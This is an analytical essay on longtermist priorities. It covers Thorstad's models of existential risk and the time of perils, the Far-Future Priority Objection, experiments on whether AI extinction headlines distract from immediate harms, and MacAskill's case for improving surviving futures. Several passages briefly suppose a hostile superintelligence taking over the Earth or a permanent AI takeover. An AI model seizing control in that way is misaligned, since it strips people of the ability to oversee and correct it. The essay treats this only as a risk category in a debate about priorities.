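If r is one in six, Ord's estimate for the present century, the whole future is worth only five centuries like this one, compared with 999 such centuries if r is 0.1 per cent.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. Humanity's chance of getting through this century rises by fr. Getting through is worth v for this century and v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which add up to v/r. The expected gain is therefore

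fr × v/r = fv.

The value of cutting risk by a given percentage doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When risk is higher, the same percentage cut prevents more of it, but the future it protects is worth proportionally less. If r is one in six, a 10 per cent cut raises the chance of survival by one in sixty. Survival at that level of risk is worth 6v, so the gain is 0.1v. The gain is also 0.1v if r is one in a thousand.

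A gain of 0.1v is like ten extra years of life for everyone on Earth, which would justify a lot of spending. But longtermist arguments usually rely on much bigger numbers. The foundation described earlier can either save a million people for certain or lower the probability of extinction by one in ten million. If 10<sup>16</sup> people are still to come, lowering the probability is worth a billion lives. But if ten billion people live in each century and the risk stays at one in six, survival is worth 60 billion lives and the same reduction is worth 6,000, so the foundation should save the million people.

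Thorstad tries several ways of restoring the bigger numbers. Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people will be alive or people will live better. If value grew in proportion to time, so that the tenth century was worth ten times the first, the 10 per cent cut would gain 0.6v. If value grew with the square of time, the cut would gain 6.6v. If value grew with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space at a steady speed in every direction, the cut would gain 109v. Thorstad doubts that people will start settling space soon enough or continue long enough, and notes that demographers expect the population to shrink.

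If r is one in six, exponential growth makes the future's expected value infinite once each century is worth at least 1.2 times the one before, which takes growth of only 0.18 per cent a year. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially for ever. If income per person kept rising by 2.1 per cent a year, it would pass 10<sup>100</sup> dollars within 110 centuries. He is surely right, but his result depends on some limit to how good a century can get.

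Lasting reforms are also worth more than temporary ones. If somebody cut the risk by 10 per cent in every century, the gain would be

f/(1 − f) × v/r = 0.67v,

nearly seven times as much as for this century alone. Halving the risk permanently would gain 6v, compared with 0.5v for halving it once. This supports the critics' advice to work on drivers of risk, such as military rivalry, as long as the reforms last. Thorstad doubts that an institution founded today could still be reducing risk in the very distant future. With r at one in six, though, it would hardly need to, since 84 per cent of the expected value falls within the next ten centuries.

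### A time of perils

The astronomical gains return if the time of perils hypothesis is true. This hypothesis, often credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.01 per cent in every later one. Surviving this century is then worth 10,000v instead of 6v. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent still raises the chance of survival by one in sixty, so it gains 10,000v ÷ 60, or about 167v. The foundation's second programme would now be worth ten million lives, so the foundation should choose it.

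The dangerous period also has to be short. The table applies Thorstad's formula to a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk, assuming a risk of one in six for as long as the danger lasts.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 1.7v | 16.7v | 167v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.1v | 80v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 3.3v | 32v |
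| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.6v | 5.3v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of reaching safety, so the value of a safe future hardly matters. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day. One faces this risk for a weekend and should do almost anything to survive. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

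Longtermists usually think existential risk is high now because of powerful new technology. That makes it harder to believe the risk will fall quickly, since future technology will presumably be more powerful still. To go from one in six to 0.01 per cent, the risk has to fall by a factor of almost 1,700 while people keep inventing things, or at least retain what they have already invented.

### Institutions, space and protective AI

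Sagan and Ord both think the trouble is that humanity has become powerful without becoming wise. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent who may grow into virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad thinks this lacks detail, so he works out what particular virtues might achieve. Some countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people. If such a country began to care about everyone, not just its own people, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk. Even if the risk then fell twentyfold, to one in 120, surviving this century would be worth only 120v, and the 10 per cent cut in this century's risk would be worth only 2v.

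This calculation leaves out the main benefit of unity, which is that rivals could stop racing each other. If competition causes much of the danger, ending it might reduce the risk by far more than the ratio of two populations. But nobody has shown that it would cut the risk by a factor of 1,700, and a world government risks permanent tyranny.

Thorstad also has little hope that governments will become much more patient. Some countries have appointed commissioners to speak for future generations, and such reforms have drawn attention to climate change, but he expects voters to reject any government that is much more patient than they are.

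Settling other planets would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to strike two worlds in quick succession. Sagan, the astronomer Milan Ćirković and Elon Musk have all argued for settlement as a way to survive. But natural risks make up only a tiny part of Ord's total. A Mars colony would be little help against an engineered disease that could travel by spacecraft, or against a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Colonies around distant stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light and they might have years of warning. Thorstad objects that such colonies are many millennia away, and that the gains shown in the table will have vanished by then.

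Economic growth might also end the danger, if richer people buy enough safety. Thorstad doubts that governments will spend as well on safety as an ideal planner would, and adds that safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a machine that deflects asteroids can also push one towards the Earth.

Protective AI is the hardest of these ideas to assess, and Thorstad leaves it out. He mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every risk, but says the question is too large for the paper. In an earlier forum version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he claims only that arguments which do not appeal to AI are too weak. A longtermist who accepts this has to hope that AI, which tops Ord's list of dangers, will also make everyone safe. The AI would have to stop every rival, like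 the aligned superintelligence that a commenter proposed in reply to Nielsen, and keep doing so for thousands of years.

AI could also make reducing this century's risk more valuable by causing the dangerous inventions to arrive together. Suppose it compressed five centuries' worth of risk into this one, without changing the total, and that later centuries were safe. The chance of catastrophe this century would be 60 per cent, and cutting it by a tenth would gain about 600v, compared with 80v when the same risk is spread over five centuries. Fast development would give people alive today much more influence over the long-term future, if they could remove a tenth of the larger risk as easily as a tenth of the smaller one.

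The 10 per cent cut can be very valuable even if the danger will probably never end. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk drops to 0.01 per cent after this century and a 90 per cent chance that it never drops, the expected gain from the cut is about 17v. Even a 1 per cent chance of safety gives 1.8v, eighteen times the gain under endless danger. A commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of similar models, thinks risk is unlikely to stay constant for long eras and would like to see models in which it gradually decays. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the longtermist case less than it first seems to, unless one is very confident that invention will always be dangerous. It also changes that case, since nearly all of the 17v comes from the less likely outcome, in which the risk drops.

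### The next donation and all the others

The philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer is more concerned about who loses out under these priorities. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, she summarises what she calls the Far-Future Priority Objection. On this view, a single decision to put the far future first may harm no one very much, but if many people keep deciding the same way, resources move away from those who need them most, particularly in poor countries.

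She illustrates the pressure with estimates from Greaves and MacAskill of what a donation of $100 achieves.

| Use of $100 | Expected lives saved or added |
|---|---|
| Insecticide-treated bednets | 0.025 |
| Asteroid deflection | 300,000 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million |
| Preventing AI takeover | 1 trillion |

These figures depend entirely on a long future. If the risk stayed at one in six per century and ten billion people lived in each century, the expected number of future people would be only about 50 billion, a twentieth of the last row's figure for a single $100.

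Balwit offers one answer to this objection in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, distinguishing between where the next donation should go and how society should spend its whole budget. Longtermists ask how important a problem is, how little others are doing about it, and how easily more work could make progress. The answers change as money arrives, so advice to give to biosecurity today doesn't imply giving to it forever. Philanthropists had committed about $20 billion to causes of this kind by 2021, but annual spending was tiny compared with the roughly $60 billion the world spends on ice cream. Balwit adds that much of the work helps people now. Many longtermists worked on Covid-19, and better food security would save lives in an ordinary famine as well as in a nuclear winter.

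The reply describes the movement's behaviour fairly, but Greaves and MacAskill apply strong longtermism to a whole society deciding how to spend its money on any cause, as well as to individual donors. Diminishing returns don't help the reply much either if one accepts the table's estimates, which make pandemic preparedness look eight billion times as good as bednets. If its returns fell in proportion to spending, a budget of $200 million a year would have to grow to more than ten thousand times the output of the world economy before bednets became the better choice. A longtermist who thinks this absurd has reason to doubt the estimates, or to limit how far anyone should act on them.

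One possible limit is a rule against causing serious near-term harm, but Hupfer doubts that it can work. She imagines a law that does not mention a minority but gradually sends resources elsewhere, leaving the minority much worse off after a decade. She thinks we could reasonably call that serious harm, even though nobody intended it or took anything away. An absolute ban on such harm would stop longtermists from repeatedly putting the far future first, but if they allow exceptions when enough is at stake, trillions of future lives will always justify one.

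Her dilemma is a serious problem for strong longtermism. It is less serious for people who think the long-term future is one key priority among others, because they can reserve a fixed share of the budget for present needs. Many governments already treat pensions and emergency relief roughly this way. However, the justification for that share would be an obligation to living people rather than a calculation about the future.

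### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

Critics of the AI debate say warnings of extinction already distract people from discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 different people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

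Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms, and another about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

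The table gives the estimated effect of reading the existential headlines. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant at the 5 per cent level after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
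| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential danger more seriously and, if anything, raised concern about immediate harm too. The only sign that they distracted people from immediate harm is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. Whatever they had read, people thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

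This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other problems. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, because participants read only a few headlines before answering. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

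Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to hold the public's attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that such campaigns have not led to sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot easily connect the end of humanity with their own lives. Drawing on tests of campaign messages with 1,063 people, they report that concern about AI rises when the message is about work, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. If they are right, campaigners who fear extinction most may do better by talking about nearer harms.

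### Money and legislation

Experiments with headlines cannot show how funders and legislators set priorities, because a survey respondent can rate two dangers nine out of ten without giving anything up. A foundation can spend each dollar only once, parliaments have limited time for hearings, and young researchers usually have to choose one field.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of distraction in what politicians and companies have done. Critics say that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns the attention of companies and lawmakers to imaginary future systems. Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains this better. Politicians and companies have also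 acted on present-day problems. The California governor who vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk signed several others on deepfakes and similar problems. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. Google took its image generator offline because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

These examples show that politicians and companies kept paying attention to existing harms, but not how much more they would have done about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist, for instance when removing biased text from training data would do little about existential risk. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. A better test would track the budgets of particular funders, or the hours legislative committees spend on each subject, and compare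 them with those of similar bodies where fear of extinction never caught on.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates the effects of automated systems, thinks the harm comes from longtermist methods. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that future people matter. They say that work on present accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but that in practice a method that multiplies a small probability by an almost endless future will always rank that future above harm to people now alive. They also object that the calculation leaves out rights and dignity because these are hard to quantify.

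Their evidence about resources includes the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. The funder's fellowship programme also placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that longtermist donors have money and access, but not that work on accountability lost either, since the donors might otherwise have given to malaria research or to nothing.

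The criticism of method is stronger, but it should be directed at the assumption that the future will be very long and fairly safe, rather than at expected value. In Thorstad's case of endless danger, the foundation used expected value and still chose to save a million living people. Present harms get lower priority when expected value is combined with that assumption, and people who expect technology to go on producing hazards have less reason to make it.

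Loi and colleagues also describe a danger that longtermists could recognise by their own standards, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with an existential threat. Ord would call the first step a risk factor. Loi and colleagues suspect that researchers neglect such long chains because short ones are easier to model, but they say more research is needed to establish this. Their programme includes tools for assessing how AI affects fundamental rights, and tests of whether chatbots mislead voters in regional elections.

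### Better surviving futures

MacAskill has challenged longtermist priorities from inside the movement. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he separates two ways of improving the long-term future. Work on "surviving" reduces the chance that extinction or a permanent AI takeover makes the future worth roughly nothing. Work on "flourishing" makes the future better if people avoid those outcomes.

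He offers some illustrative numbers, which he says are close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that a surviving future is worth 10 per cent of the best one people could feasibly reach. Removing every threat to survival would add

0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent

of the best possible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add

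0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent,

which is 36 times as much. Raising the average surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as ending all risk to survival. With a 99 per cent chance of surviving and futures worth 1 per cent of the best, the ratio is almost 10,000.

He also suspects that work on survival saves worse futures than average, since a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run. And most people already want to avoid dying in a catastrophe, whereas few think about how good civilisation will be in ten thousand years. He concedes that nobody knows how to improve the distant future reliably, so he claims only that trying to improve it is in the same range of importance as work on survival. His suggestions for improving it include preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good and reflective values, and deciding early how to govern space and treat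 digital minds.

This ranking would hold even if the risk stayed high forever. With r at one in six, making every future century 10 per cent better gains 0.5v, five times as much as cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent. If the risk instead falls to 0.01 per cent after this century, the gains are 833v and 167v, so the ratio is still five. Thorstad's argument therefore shrinks the value of both kinds of work by the same proportion. But the comparison assumes that the improvement lasts as long as humanity does. That is a strong assumption, since few constitutions have lasted even three centuries.

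Bostrom's maxipok rule doesn't allow for this trade. It ranks a 90 per cent chance of a modest future above an 89 per cent chance of a better one. If those futures were worth 10 and 12 per cent of the best possible future, the second would have the higher expected value, 10.7 per cent against 9.

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against the rule in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They accept that it would be right if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best, because avoiding disaster would then be almost the only thing that mattered. But they think many futures lie in between. According to their summary, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, values, institutions and the distribution of power could become locked in during the coming century, and people can affect whether this happens, when, and what becomes locked in, even if the chance of an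 existential catastrophe stays the same. In a February 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill argued that a coalition of democracies could build superintelligence more safely than any single actor.

A commenter on the forum version of *Against Maxipok* objected that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, and that a rule of thumb cannot be false. On this reading, MacAskill and Assadi have refuted "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly everyone who wants to do the most good impartially should follow the rule. The objection is fair to Bostrom's wording, but it leaves open how often the rule leads to bad decisions. It will do so often if futures vary as much as MacAskill thinks.

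Defenders of maxipok could also say that the rule already covers much of what worries him. If people locked in a society worth 10 per cent of what was possible, they would have lost most of humanity's potential, which is an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition. Greaves's definition instead measures a loss against what people could previously have expected. If they could never have expected more than 10 per cent, ending up there would not be a catastrophe. Researchers could therefore agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether preventing a mediocre future counts as reducing existential risk.

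A more troubling reply is that some futures could be worse than nothing. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* criticises a model from the series in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, each between zero and one. The model shows how small failures compound, since ten factors at 80 per cent give a future worth only 11 per cent of the best. But it cannot produce a negative number, although people might create far more suffering than happiness. Suppose nine surviving futures in ten are worth 10 per cent of the best, and the tenth is as bad as the best is good. The average is then −1 per cent, and raising the chance of survival would make the expected outcome slightly worse. MacAskill says these dangers could be the top priority, though his series is mostly about making good futures better.

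MacAskill's approach gives longtermists reason to count hazards that threaten neither extinction nor collapse, such as AI that permanently entrenches a mildly unjust government. It still gives little weight to disasters from which humanity recovers. To count those disasters, longtermists would have to rely on special obligations to people living now, which he allows for.
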